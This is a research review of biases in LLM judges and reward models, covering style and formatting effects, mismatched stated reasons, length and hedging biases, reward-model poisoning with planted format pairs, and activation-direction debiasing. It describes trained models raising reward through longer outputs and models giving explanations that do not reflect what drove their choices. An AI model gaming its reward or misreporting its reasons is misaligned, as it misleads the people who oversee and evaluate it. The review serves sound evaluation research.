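Ji and colleagues measured sensitivity to style as the average absolute difference between the scores for a restyled idea and for a plain paraphrase of it. The difference averaged 0.566 points across four general-purpose judges, five criteria and three amounts of background reading. This figure somewhat overstates the effect of style, because an absolute difference also includes random variation between the two scores.

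The effect was largest for clarity, at 1.185 points, and next largest for feasibility, at 0.702. The clarity score could reasonably change, since a verbose text may well be less clear. But a research plan doesn't become more or less feasible because someone describes it more confidently. If all these figures cover the same judges, the other three criteria (novelty, significance and rigour) averaged only about 0.31, so random variation is unlikely to explain the whole shift in feasibility. That shift is better evidence of a halo effect than the correlations between criteria, because it comes from changing the text.

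Ji and colleagues also paired plainly written good ideas with worse ideas in impressive language. On average, the judges gave the good idea a strictly higher score in 55.4% of these pairs, but the rate varied widely between models. Without background reading, it was 94% for Qwen3.5-4B, 75% for DeepSeek-V3.2, 63% for Qwen3.5-27B and 1% for Llama-3.1-8B. Ties counted as failures, which may be why the larger Qwen model did worse than the smaller one. The larger model's scores changed little with style, but it often failed to separate good ideas from bad ones.

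Llama-3.1-8B comes closest to a veto. Its scores changed by 1.354 points with style, more than any other judge's, so it wasn't giving every idea the same mark. But the researchers didn't run a flip test, and the other judges' results show that such extreme behaviour isn't typical, even of small models.

Telling the judges to consider the influence of style before scoring raised the average only from 55.4% to 57.1%. A separately trained program that labelled each text's style and warned the judge about it raised the figure to 89.9%. The program was trained on rewritten ideas of the same general type, so it might do less well with styles that nobody had planned. The problem is moderate for someone choosing which ideas to fund, because restyling the ideas changed 4.6% of the places in the top five and 15.9% of those in the top thirty.

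Formatting has a strong effect when nothing else differs. In *Judging the Judges* (2026), four of five judges chose a version with markdown formatting, such as headings and bullet points, over plain prose with identical content in 73% to 97% of 30 pairs. GPT-4o chose the markdown version in 53%, and two human annotators chose it in 57% on average. These percentages can't show that formatting overrides content, because both versions had the same content. A judge that used formatting only to break ties could choose markdown every time.

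### Reasons that don't match the choice

LLM judges usually explain their verdicts, but *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (Freedman and Toni, 2026) shows why reading those explanations is an unreliable way to find a veto. Freedman and Toni gave models choices between two options, such as two drugs, each rated low, medium or high on four attributes. In every pair, each option was better on at least one attribute. The model had to choose one option and name the attribute that mattered most.

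They tested four model families, including GPT-5-mini and Qwen3-14B, with and without extended reasoning. For each model and topic, they estimated how much each attribute counted from 400 pairs, then predicted choices on another 100 with the formula

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = \beta_0 + \sum_f \beta_f d_f$$

where $p$ is the probability of choosing option A, and $d_f$ is the number of levels by which A is ahead on attribute $f$. For example, suppose that efficacy has a fitted weight of 1.2 and safety 0.8, with $\beta_0$ at zero. If drug A is one level better on efficacy and one level worse on safety, with no other differences, the sum is 0.4 and the model should choose A about 60% of the time. The main reason for choosing A is then efficacy, which contributes 1.2.

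The formula predicted 80.4% of the choices correctly, but the attribute the model named had the largest contribution only 61.0% of the time. Asking the model to score each attribute's importance separately did no better, at 61.3%.

Some of these mismatches are harmless. If two attributes contribute almost equally, either is a fair answer. Among the quarter of cases with the smallest gap between the top two contributions, 42% of the stated reasons disagreed with the estimate, compared with 11% in the quarter with the largest gap. (For these figures, Freedman and Toni worked from the option that the model had actually chosen.)

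They then removed attributes to see which ones the choice depended on. In 314 cases, the model's stated reason differed from the one estimated by a simple formula fitted to its earlier choices. Removing the estimated attribute changed the choice 59.2% of the time, compared with 36.0% for the stated one. So the formula often identified what the choice depended on better than the model's own explanation did.

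A halo effect can't easily explain these errors, because the models could read every rating and had no text to misjudge. Like the students who misreported why they disliked an instructor's accent, the models could give a plausible reason that wasn't the main one. But irrelevant attributes included as a control, such as the symmetry of a drug's packaging, were almost never the stated reason or the estimated one, so the models' choices weren't random and their explanations weren't arbitrary.

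Choosing between short lists of ratings is much easier than judging two essays, so the 61% figure may not apply to ordinary LLM judges. The method should still work for them, as long as someone can score the texts on each criterion independently of the verdict. *JudgeProfile* (2026), which studies subjectivity in LLM judges, uses 87 attributes, including readability, humor and verbosity.

### More recent judges

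Most of the judges in these studies are small or date from 2023 and 2024, so newer judges may not share their faults. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, point out that replacing the judge can change the scores of unchanged answers. They examined this for Qwen3 judges of different sizes and for successive versions of MiniMax's M2 model.

Stronger judges still make substantial errors with rubrics. *Benchmarking Frontier LLMs on Arabic Cultural and Sociolinguistic Knowledge* (2026) compared several with human experts on 302 responses. GPT-5.4's scores differed from the experts' by 10.2 percentage points on average, Claude Opus 4.7's by 11.4 and Grok 4.3's by 13.0. Claude was also too lenient, by 6.1 points on average. Most of the criteria in that rubric took points off for faults, so leniency meant overlooking or excusing them. That would be a serious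 weakness in a judge that is supposed to reject an answer for a single dangerous mistake.

Prompt wording can greatly affect even a very accurate judge. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026), DeepSeek V4 Pro was right 99.6% of the time with the basic prompt design and 82.3% with the long one, mostly because it rejected things it should have accepted. GPT-5.5 stayed at 98% or above with both.

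None of these figures shows whether a recent judge's verdict follows from its scores on the criteria, and high agreement with people wouldn't show that either. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) argues that developers adopt LLM essay markers because of agreement statistics, which don't reveal a halo effect or unusual severity. Agreement between several LLM judges is even weaker evidence. Mukherjee and colleagues (2026) warn in *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* that judges may agree only because they all reduce different criteria to much the same score. The four judges that tied style so closely to the overall score in 2024 may therefore not be independent evidence of that link.

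The 2024 experiment on altered answers would be cheap to repeat, since the original cost about $25 in model fees. A better version would vary the number of wrong facts, ask for a separate correctness score after every change of tone, and compare sarcastic correct answers with friendly wrong ones.

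## Surface features in reward models and what happens when one is removed

A reward model has no written criteria, and its training favours any feature that helps to predict which answers won. If $y_w$ won a comparison on question $x$ and $y_l$ lost it, developers adjust the score $r$ to minimise

$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log \sigma\big(r(x_i, y_{w,i}) - r(x_i, y_{l,i})\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

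This loss is the Bradley-Terry formula used as a training objective. It falls whenever the winner's score rises relative to the loser's, whatever the reason.

*Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that always choosing the longer answer would reproduce about 57% of the human votes on Chatbot Arena. At that rate, a reward model that could detect only length would do best by scoring the longer answer ln(0.57/0.43), or 0.28 points, higher. Real reward models also detect content, and one that measured quality perfectly would need length only if raters valued length for its own sake. But length is far easier to detect than an error such as a wrong dose, so the weight on length tends to include the effect of quality that the model can't detect.

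Training a language model against those scores magnifies the preference. Developers usually penalise the language model for moving away from its starting point, $\pi_0$. If $\beta$ is the strength of that penalty, the ideal end point of training is

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_0(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

With $\beta = 0.1$, a lead of 0.28 points multiplies the odds of the longer answer by about 17. A language model that initially wrote the long version half the time would end up writing it 94% of the time, or more than 99% with $\beta = 0.05$, even though the raters chose the longer answer in only 57% of cases.

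According to Lamparth and colleagues, Singhal and colleagues (2023) found that one of the main ways trained models raise their reward is by producing longer outputs. RM-Bench (2024) tested reward models on pairs of answers in which the worse answer had the more appealing length or formatting. Its top-ranked model chose the better answer in only 46.6% of these pairs.

### What 1,500 planted pairs can do

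Li, Cheng and colleagues (2025) show in *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* that a small amount of biased data can bias a reward model. They started with 71,600 pairs of answers with clearly different quality scores. Following a method from earlier work, they added pairs in which both answers had the same wording but one was in bold or laid out as a list, and labelled the formatted answer as the winner. They added roughly 500 bold pairs (0.7% of the training data) and roughly 1,000 list pairs (1.4%).

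The resulting reward model favoured bold answers 89.0% of the time and lists 92.5% of the time, where 50% would be ideal. The effect is so large because the answers in a planted pair differ only in format, so the model can reduce its loss on those pairs only by scoring format. The other pairs do little to counter this unless their preferred answers are plainer than their rejected ones.

The experiment shows that a reward model can easily learn to give higher scores for formatting. Like the evidence that LLM judges prefer markdown, it doesn't show that bold text would make up for a wrong answer.

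Deleting the format-biased pairs brought the two rates back to 49.0% and 52.5%, but accuracy fell by about 4 to 8 points in all four categories of RewardBench, a standard test for reward models. This drop is surprisingly large, since the filter removed only 2% of the data and targeted misleading pairs, though it may have removed useful ones as well.

A reward model can learn to favour length even when the preferred answers in its training data are shorter on average. In another of the study's datasets, preferred answers averaged 623 tokens and rejected ones 707, counting the question, yet the scores of a reward model trained on it had a correlation of 0.53 with length on RM-Bench. Li and colleagues attribute this to the training objective, but a few very long rejected answers could also have raised the average, or the underlying language model may already have associated length with quality.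 Whatever the cause, comparing average lengths in the training data is not an adequate check for length bias.

### Corrected too far

Developers have known about length bias for years, and some now choose their training data to remove it. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested whether this had worked in five reward models. The oldest was OpenAssistant's DeBERTa model from 2023. The other four were three Skywork-Reward-V2 models and one from the Allen Institute for AI, all near the top of the field when tested.

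The test used school mathematics problems because a correct solution can be padded without becoming wrong. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct attempted each problem 100 times, and the researchers took one correct and one incorrect attempt, which averaged 171 and 184 words respectively. They then told the same model to rewrite the correct solution at two or three times the length, and these rewrites averaged 477 words. The researchers checked whether each reward model scored the correct solution above the incorrect one, first using the concise version and then the verbose one. An unbiased reward model should do equally well both times.

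| Reward model | Concise correct answer wins | Verbose correct answer wins | Verbose correct answer wins after repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% | 46.6% |
| Skywork, Qwen 0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | 75.9% |
| Skywork, Qwen 8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | 81.4% |
| Skywork, Llama 8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | 69.8% |
| AllenAI, Llama 8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | 75.5% |

DeBERTa couldn't tell right answers from wrong ones at all when their lengths were similar. When the correct answer was long and the wrong one short, it scored 83.7%, entirely because it favored longer answers. A test using only such pairs would have ranked it first among the five reward models.

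The four newer models have the opposite bias. AllenAI's model scored the wrong answer higher in 19% of pairs when the correct answer was concise and in 44% when it was verbose. So for at least a quarter of the problems, padding the correct answer was enough to make the model prefer the wrong one. Some of this penalty may be fair, since an 8-billion-parameter model asked to pad a solution can make it harder to follow, but a correct solution that is hard to follow is still better than a wrong one.

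Hedging had an even larger effect. On four sets of general knowledge, reasoning and mathematics questions, Fein and colleagues compared "The answer is X" with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is X". They argue that a reward model should rank a plain correct answer highest, followed by a hedged correct one, a hedged wrong one and a plain wrong one. All five models gave hedged answers lower scores, whether or not the answer was right. When the correct answer included the hedge, accuracy fell by an average of 22.6 percentage points, ranging from 9.4 for DeBERTa to 30.6 for the smallest Skywork model. A language model trained on such scores would learn to leave out hedges even when it is uncertain.

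### A tilt that often decides

These biases mostly influence comparisons without deciding them on their own. AllenAI's model favors brevity, but verbose correct answers still won 56% of their comparisons with wrong answers less than half as long. They would have lost every one if brevity always decided the outcome. DeBERTa favors length, but an absolute preference would have given the verbose correct answers a 100% win rate.

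The penalty for hedging comes closer to a veto. On the mathematics questions it ranked correctly, the Skywork model built on Llama scored the plain correct answer above the hedged one essentially every time. A hedged correct answer beat a plain wrong one in only 26.5% of the mathematics questions, but in 66.8% of those from PlausibleQA, a set of factual questions. A veto would have kept both figures near zero. A heavy weight on hedging would produce this difference between subjects if the model detected wrong facts more reliably than wrong sums.

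Even a very small bias in a reward model's scores can determine which of two answers is chosen. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida, 2026) gives an example with two answers to the question of why leaves change colour in autumn. One is long, has bold passages and invents an "autumn hormone", while the other is short, plain and correct. The reward model FsfairX scored the first −3.0312 and the second −3.0468. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, that difference gives the first answer a 50.4% chance of being preferred. The model therefore rated the two almost equally, but anyone who picks the answer with the higher score gets the false one.

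This matters most during training, when the reward model compares answers that one language model has written to the same question. These answers are often similar in quality, so a small bonus for style can decide many of the comparisons. Likewise, the weighted rule in the earlier example looked lexicographic because the outputs hardly varied.

None of these studies ran a full flip test. We also can't tell from a reward model's structure whether one feature overrides the rest. The final score is usually a weighted sum of the model's internal activations, but earlier layers can combine features in any way, including using one as a gate for the others.

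### Removing a direction

Fein and colleagues propose a repair that needs no retraining. As a reward model processes an answer, it turns the text into a long list of numbers, its activations, and computes the score from the last of these lists. Many features correspond roughly to a direction in the space of activations, so that moving along the direction means more of the feature. To find the direction for verbosity, the researchers averaged the activations $h$ for verbose correct answers, subtracted the average for concise correct answers to the same questions, and scaled the result to length one. Calling that direction $p$, the repair replaces each $h$ with

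$$h' = h - \alpha\,(p \cdot h)\,p$$

With $\alpha = 1$, this removes everything that lies along $p$ and leaves the rest alone.

Suppose a toy reward model has two activations, the first for verbosity and the second for correctness, and computes its score as −0.5 times the first plus the second. A verbose correct answer with activations (6, 4) scores 1, which is lower than the 2 scored by a concise wrong answer with activations (2, 3). Setting the first activation to zero changes the scores to 4 and 3, so the correct answer now scores higher. This would also remove the effect of verbosity if its weight were +0.5, so nobody has to know beforehand whether a reward model favours long answers or short ones.

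Among the real models, the repair closed most of the gap for three of the four newer ones, as the last column of the table shows. The improvement for Skywork's Llama model was too small to be statistically significant. DeBERTa's score fell to 46.6%, which is also a kind of success because the repair removed an advantage unrelated to correctness. Removing the direction for hedging cut the average penalty to between −3.6 and 1.8 points. Across the five models, the length repair lowered accuracy on RewardBench 2, a newer version of the standard test, only from 70.1% to 69.3%. AllenAI's model fell more, from 79.8% to 77.9%.

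The method fails when the unwanted feature shares a direction with something useful. The clearest case is agreement with the user, which a reward model should score highly only when the user's suggested answer is right. On one set of questions, removing the direction for agreement reduced how often Skywork's larger Qwen model accepted a user's wrong answer when it had been right itself, from 36.5% to 16.0%. It also reduced how often the model accepted a right answer when it had been wrong itself, from 57.0% to 16.8%. For AllenAI's model on mathematics, both results got worse. Its acceptance of wrong suggestions rose from 75.6% to 88.7%, and its acceptance of correct ones fell from 96.3% to 27.6%.

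The amount removed also matters. Fein and colleagues attached the labels "low", "medium" and "high" confidence to answers and checked whether the label the reward model scored highest matched how often the model was right. For AllenAI's model, the correlation was 0.27 before any confidence directions were removed. Removing half of them raised it to 0.33, but removing all of them lowered it to 0.10, presumably because some of the preference for confident answers had reflected real knowledge.

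They also found that reward models favour or penalise the writing style of particular language models. The correlations were weak, about 0.1 on average and 0.2 to 0.4 for some language models. Because style is so entangled with content, they doubt that removing any single direction could fix this.

### Shorter, surer and wrong more often

A simpler remedy for long answers is to subtract points for length while training the language model. Lamparth and colleagues tried this with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, using GRPO and Skywork's Llama reward model. They deducted 0, 4 or 8 points from the reward for every 100 tokens in an answer, and ran each setting four times. They then tested the models on multiple-choice questions from MMLU and open questions from TriviaQA, where the model had to give an answer and its probability of being right.

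| | Before training | No penalty | Penalty of 4 | Penalty of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| Correct on multiple-choice questions | 60% | 61% | 61% | 62% |
| Correct on open questions | 56% | 56% | 52% | 41% |
| Average stated confidence | 81% | 80% | 82% | 84% |

The penalty shortened the answers. Multiple-choice accuracy stayed the same, so a developer who checked only length and MMLU would have called the correction a success. But accuracy on open questions fell by 15 points under the larger penalty, and the model became slightly more confident. Its stated confidence also became less informative, as the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer had a higher stated probability than a randomly chosen wrong one fell from 72% to 65%. Training without the penalty caused none of this damage, which rules out RLHF itself as the cause.

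Lamparth and colleagues call this reward bias substitution, meaning that the pressure to score well moves from the penalised feature to another. Reward models already give hedged answers lower scores, and a length penalty pushes answers further towards sounding sure because hedging takes extra words.

The harm is better established than this explanation. The gap between stated confidence and accuracy grew from 24 points to 43, but falling accuracy accounts for 15 of those 19 points and rising confidence for only 4. The researchers didn't directly measure whether the reward for confidence had gained influence, and substitution alone doesn't explain why the model became less accurate. They also used only one small language model and one reward model. Accuracy after the larger penalty is uncertain, with a 95% interval from 29% to 52%, and the changes under the smaller penalty could be due to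 chance.

### Why a fixed set of answers can't reveal the harm

Most tests of reward models use a fixed collection of answers and check whether the better ones score higher. Adding confident wrong answers would show whether the reward model rewards confidence, but not what a language model will do when trained on the corrected scores. That depends on how length, confidence and accuracy are correlated in the answers that language model can write.

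Lamparth and colleagues prove the point with a simple mathematical model. Suppose a reward adds up length, confidence and accuracy, while only accuracy really matters, and a correction removes length from the sum. Each feature varies by the same amount in the starting model's answers, following a normal distribution. If $\rho_{LA}$ is the correlation between length and accuracy in those answers and $\rho_{LC}$ the correlation between length and confidence, the correction changes the results of training by

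$$\Delta \text{accuracy} = -\frac{\rho_{LA}}{\beta}, \qquad \Delta \text{confidence} = -\frac{\rho_{LC}}{\beta}$$

Removing the reward for length improves accuracy if the starting model's longer answers tend to be less accurate, and reduces it if they tend to be more accurate, perhaps because the model works through the problem in them. If its longer answers hedge more, $\rho_{LC}$ is negative and removing the reward raises confidence. The reward model, the correction and the test answers are identical in all these cases, so every test score is too. Labeling each test answer with its true quality doesn't help, because the missing information is about the starting model's answers.

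As a partial exception, a researcher can estimate the outcome of training by reweighting the test answers if they come from the model that is about to be trained. The estimate becomes unreliable when training leads to answers that the starting model rarely writes.

An effective way to test a correction is to train the same language model with the reward model from before and after it, or at least to use each version to pick the best of many answers from that language model. Researchers then compare the two sets of outputs for true quality and for features that the correction did not target. Lamparth and colleagues recommend tracking at least length, confidence and agreement with the user, and repeating the test with a second starting model. Even then, the test only detects shifts to features that researchers measure.

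They looked for this evidence in 30 published works on correcting preference-trained models and found that none reported all of it. In five, true quality fell in at least one setting. Twelve others reported better outputs after training or selection but did not track a stated set of other features, and the remaining 13 did not measure output quality at all. The corrections in those last 25 works may have succeeded, but nobody can tell whether they improved quality without side effects.

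The researchers' own retest revealed two of the five failures. In it, a small language model wrote 64 answers to each question, and five reward models each selected the highest-scoring one. One failure was the repair by Fein and colleagues, several of whom also wrote the survey. The other was a method Huang and colleagues published in 2025, which fits a curve of score against length over a whole collection of answers and subtracts it. Across the collection, this cut the average size of the correlation between score and length from 0.32 to 0.04. But selection compares answers to the same question, and among those the correlation rose slightly, from 0.10 to 0.12. This can happen if some questions call for long answers and also attract high scores, because subtracting the overall trend then penalises length on every question. With AllenAI's reward model, the method lowered the accuracy of the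 selected mathematics answers from 71.5% to 67.9%.

The repair by Fein and colleagues did better. It brought the correlation within questions closer to zero for all five reward models on general requests and, by a length-adjusted measure, improved selections for four of them but worsened them for AllenAI's model.

### Two other corrections from 2026

Shinoda and colleagues intervene on individual neurons instead of a direction. They look for neurons whose activity rises or falls with one of five simple measures, such as length, exclamation marks or bold text, and fix those neurons, less than 2% of the total, at their median values. In the example about autumn leaves, this intervention put the correct answer ahead by 0.06 points.

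They also compared their method with the curve-fitting one on RM-Bench, which has "easy" pairs, where style favours the better answer, and "hard" pairs, where it favours the worse one. A reward model that ignored style would do equally well on both. The original FsfairX chose correctly in 88% of easy pairs and 50% of hard ones. After curve-fitting, the figures were 60% and 80%, so the bias had reversed. Overall accuracy stayed at 71%, so the overcorrection was visible only when the two kinds of pair were scored separately.

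Shinoda and colleagues present their method as avoiding this trade-off, but for FsfairX it did so mainly by changing very little, with accuracy of 89% on easy pairs and 49% on hard ones. A loss on easy pairs is not always a fault, since some of the original accuracy there came from style. For a smaller reward model called GRM, curve-fitting lowered accuracy on easy pairs from 87% to 70% and raised it on hard pairs from 46% to 67%, which is close to ignoring style. Overall accuracy rose by a point.

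*BIASREDUCER* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) changes only the final weights that turn activations into a score. It prepares a separate edit for each of several features, including length, confidence and agreement with the user. For each new set of answers, it estimates which features are driving the scores and applies the matching edits, without needing to know which answers people preferred. This avoids correcting for length where length isn't causing a problem.

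Combining several edits raised average accuracy across five reward models from 52.5% to 60.8% on the hard pairs of RM-Bench. Accuracy rose by 18 points on Arena votes where style conflicted with people's choices. The edits raised one model's agreement with the human choice on those pairs from 20% to 56%. The initial 20% is closer to a veto than most of the results above. However, accuracy on hard pairs can rise whether an edit repairs a model or overcorrects it, as the curve-fitting results show. To limit the damage, Liu and colleagues capped how much each edit could reduce accuracy on ordinary preference data.

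They also trained language models on the edited scores, which most of the surveyed works did not do. Claude Sonnet 5 rated the results as less wordy and less inclined to flatter the user, with about the same overall quality. The stable quality rating is reassuring, but it could miss a loss like the one under the length penalty, where accuracy held steady on multiple-choice questions but fell by 15 points on open questions.

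## Raters who see the same qualities but rank them differently

Most reward models learn from the votes of many people, who often disagree. If two raters prefer different methotrexate answers, one may have missed the words "every morning", or both may have noticed them and one still cared more about the headings. A rater who missed the words needs help checking the dose, while one who saw them and still voted for the headings needs a rule about what matters most, because closer reading wouldn't change the vote.

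### Agreement on the parts

*JudgeProfile*, a study led by researchers at Meta and published in September 2026, measured these two sources of disagreement separately. The researchers asked 21 LLM judges which answer was better in each of 50,013 pairs from 17 public datasets. In separate calls, the judges said which answer had more of each of 87 attributes, such as clarity, factual accuracy and verbosity, but not whether having more was good. Every judge made each comparison twice, with the order of the answers swapped, for a total of 182.7 million calls. The researchers counted a comparison only if the judge picked the same answer both times.

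On average, two judges that chose the same winner agreed on 91.9% of attribute comparisons, and two that chose different winners agreed on 85.9%. Both figures exclude two small models that picked whichever answer came second about 80% of the time. For example, 19 judges split 8 to 11 over which of two home workout plans was better. All 19 found the second plan more specific, and all 18 that gave a consistent answer found the first more insightful.

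Seven people showed the same pattern on 21 pairs that had divided the models. Two people agreed on the winner 57.6% of the time and on the attributes 92.8% of the time. This shows that the pattern occurs in people but doesn't show how common it is. The researchers hand-picked the pairs, asked about only two or three attributes for each, and always asked for the overall verdict first.

The models' high agreement depends heavily on the rule about consistent answers. When two judges chose different winners, both had given a consistent answer on only 22% of the attribute comparisons. Across all comparable pairs, judges agreed on 90.7% of attributes and 77.1% of winners with the rule. When the researchers used only one reading of each pair, the figures were 76.5% and 76.7%, so agreement was no longer higher on attributes than on winners. The 85.9% therefore applies to qualities that both judges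 can detect reliably, and these may be a small part of what separates two answers.

The average also hides much lower agreement about whether an answer is right. The table covers all 21 judges, and 50% would be chance.

| Attribute | Agreement when judges chose the same winner | Agreement when they chose different winners |
|---|---|---|
| Verbosity | 93.5% | 92.5% |
| Organization | 94.5% | 92.3% |
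| Harmfulness | 92.2% | 91.5% |
| Strategy quality | 91.0% | 68.4% |
| Final-answer correctness | 91.9% | 66.0% |
| Factual accuracy | 86.9% | 64.2% |

Judges that disagree about the winner nearly always agree about which answer is longer, but often disagree about which one is correct. Different priorities may therefore not explain why they disagree when an answer contains an error such as a wrong dose. The drop from 92% to 66% may have occurred because disagreement about correctness led the judges to choose different winners, or because each judge rated its favourite as correct since it already preferred it, which would be a halo effect. Asking each question in a separate call stops a judge from copying its own verdict, but the same general impression could still shape both replies.

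### Each judge's weights

The researchers estimated each judge's priorities with the same kind of formula as Freedman and Toni, predicting the judge's verdicts from its own attribute comparisons. Each attribute enters a weighted sum as 1 if the judge consistently finds more of it in answer A, −1 if in B, and 0 if the judge gives no consistent answer. Suppose one judge gives insightfulness a weight of 0.8 and specificity 0.3. If one of the two workout plans were more insightful, the other were more specific, and they were otherwise equal, this judge would choose the more insightful plan 62% of the time. A judge with the two weights reversed would choose it 38% of the time, even though both judges see the same qualities in the plans.

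The fitted weights were stable for each judge but varied between judges. Estimates from two halves of the data gave a reliability of 0.91 to 0.99, while the weights of different judges correlated at only 0.61 on average. The differences remained when the researchers used the majority's attribute comparisons for every judge, so they can't all come from judges perceiving the attributes differently. In these fits, Gemma-4-31B gave more weight to following instructions than to correctness, and Gemma-3-27B gave more to empathy than to correctness. For Mistral-Small-24B, formatting had the largest positive weight of all 87 attributes.

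None of these weights looks like a veto. In the shared fits, every judge's largest positive weight was smaller than its next two combined, so advantages on those two attributes could together outweigh an advantage on the top one. That can't happen under a lexicographic rule. But this is only moderate evidence, because attributes such as factual accuracy and step correctness overlap, and the fit may spread one criterion's influence across several of them. A veto that a judge applied only to certain questions would also appear as an ordinary weight.

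Perception still accounts for part of the disagreement. When two judges shared at least 20 consistent attribute comparisons and agreed on all of them, they chose different winners 14.5% of the time, compared with 21.8% when they conflicted on at least one attribute. With a minimum of 40 shared attributes, the 14.5% fell to 7.5%. Some of the apparent difference in priorities may therefore come from attributes that one of the judges couldn't compare consistently, although pairs of outputs with so many clear differences may also be easier to judge.

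The researchers also replaced one component of the fitted model at a time. Using another judge's weights lowered the accuracy of the predicted verdicts from 82.2% to 79.9%, while replacing the attribute comparisons lowered it to 73.9%. Because the two replacements differ in size, we can't tell from these results which cause matters more, but there is no reason here to think perception matters less than weighting.

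### Changing only the weights

A developer who wants a judge to follow different priorities can keep its attribute comparisons and fit new weights. *JudgeProfile* fitted them to each dataset's reference labels, which record the better answer according to people, another model or a benchmark. The researchers fitted the weights on three quarters of the labelled pairs and tested them on the rest. Average agreement with the labels rose from 66.48% to 71.97%, and all 21 judges improved.

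RM-Bench alone accounts for more than a quarter of that gain. Without it, the average gain is 3.99 points. The researchers used only RM-Bench pairs with a plain, better answer and an elaborate, worse one, and the longer answer was the better one in just 3.8% of them. Accuracy on these pairs rose from 65% to 94%, probably because the new weights penalised length and formatting. Like the overcorrected reward models, a judge with these weights might do badly when the better answer is the elaborate one.

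Reweighting lowered average accuracy by 2.35 points on JudgeBench, where only one of the two answers is correct. Some of the strongest judges lost the most, with Kimi-K3 falling from 93.5% to 80.5% and Gemma-4-26B from 89.6% to 75.3%. A plausible reason is that a strong judge works out the solution when asked for a verdict, whereas a sum of 87 comparisons, fitted to only 463 pairs, lets a wrong answer make up for its error in other comparisons. Reweighting therefore seems better suited to questions of taste than of fact.

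The researchers compared reweighting with two alternatives on four judges. The first listed the six attributes with the largest fitted weights as criteria in the prompt. The second was fine-tuning, which adjusts the language model itself. The table gives the percentage of test pairs on which each version matched the label.

| Method | Qwen3.5-4B | Qwen3.5-9B | Qwen3.5-27B | Llama-4-Scout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
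| Unchanged judge | 63.8 | 66.7 | 70.8 | 66.9 |
| Six criteria in the prompt | 66.8 | 68.1 | 73.3 | 68.1 |
| New weights on the same six | 68.6 | 70.9 | 73.3 | 70.7 |
| New weights on all 87 | 69.5 | 71.6 | 74.3 | 72.0 |
| Fine-tuning, 256 labels per dataset | 65.7 | 66.4 | 71.0 | 64.8 |
| New weights, 256 labels per dataset | 67.8 | 70.8 | 72.5 | 70.2 |
| Fine-tuning, all labels | 72.9 | 73.5 | 75.7 | 68.5 |

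The prompt lists the criteria but leaves the judge to decide how much each one matters, which may be why it usually helps less than fitted weights. Fine-tuning works best for the three Qwen judges, but only with all 35,156 labels. With few labels, reweighting is the better choice, though comparing two answers in both orders takes 174 calls with 87 attributes, or 12 with six, instead of one.

### Why people's votes split

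Similar disagreements had already appeared in two datasets that developers use to train reward models. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) obtained the individual votes behind MultiPref, which has four raters per pair, and HelpSteer2, which has three to five. Raters favoured different answers in 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs, not counting pairs where nobody had more than a slight preference.

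The researchers read samples of the disputed pairs and noted likely causes, often several for one pair. Length was the most common, at 38% in MultiPref and 44% in HelpSteer2. Format came up in 20% and 32%, an ambiguous request in 20% and 22%, aesthetic taste in 14% and 22%, and factual or other errors in 14% and 24%. In MultiPref, 20% of the pairs involved two different ways of refusing a request. Zhang and colleagues concluded that most disagreement reflects personal preference and that developers are wrong to treat it as noise. But they inferred the causes from the texts without asking the raters, so a vote that looks like a reaction to length could have come from an error that only one rater noticed.

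The frequent disputes over length also change how to read the leaderboard results. Arena's positive length coefficient is an average over its visitors. Some of them may well prefer short answers, and for them the weight on length would be negative.

Raters may also disagree for reasons other than different priorities. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that some raters have no stable preference and answer only because the task requires it. When the researchers removed the most inconsistent raters, the majority judgment on harmfulness reversed for 18.6% of prompts. Other raters interpret the question differently, such as when one takes "helpful" to mean informative and another takes it to mean emotionally supportive. Asking the same question twice can identify a rater who answers at random, but not one who consistently gives the word another meaning.

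### A trade-off that no rater makes

Suppose that 60% of raters always choose the longer answer and 40% always choose the more correct one. Each rater follows one criterion and ignores the other. Whenever the longer answer is wrong and the shorter one is right, the votes split 60 to 40. Anyone who saw only the totals would wrongly conclude that each rater weighs length against correctness and cares slightly more about length.

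Real raters make mistakes. If each one votes against their own rule 5% of the time, a long wrong answer gets 59% of the votes against a short correct one, and a long correct answer gets 95% against a short wrong one. A Bradley-Terry fit with one term for each criterion reproduces both figures exactly, with weights of 1.65 for length and 1.29 for correctness, so it looks like an ordinary weighted rule.

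The fit predicts the wrong split when the errors get worse. If a second serious error takes another 1.29 points off the long answer, the fit predicts that its share of the votes will fall from 59% to 28%. But the share stays at 59%, because the length-first raters ignore errors and the others were already voting against the long answer. Checking whether the split changes when the errors get worse is a version of the flip test for pooled votes.

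Records of who cast each vote would show the two camps more directly. Each rater could judge ten pairs in which the longer answer is less correct. If all raters made the same trade-off, most would choose the longer answer five to seven times. In this crowd, six raters in ten would choose it nearly every time, and the other four almost never would. The check needs several such votes from each person, so it won't work on a leaderboard where most visitors vote only once.

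Training a language model on such votes magnifies the majority's preference, as it did with the 57% preference for length. With the same penalty strength of 0.1, a language model that initially wrote the two answers equally often would end up writing the long wrong one 98% of the time. The raters who put correctness first make up 40% of the crowd and would get their preferred answer 2% of the time. (A long correct answer would satisfy everyone, so the harm is limited to questions where the model can't write one.)

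Taking a majority vote makes the split harder to see. The length-first camp has the majority 65% of the time with three raters drawn at random, 68% with five, and about 98% with 101. Adding raters therefore makes the result follow the larger camp's rule more reliably and hides the disagreement.

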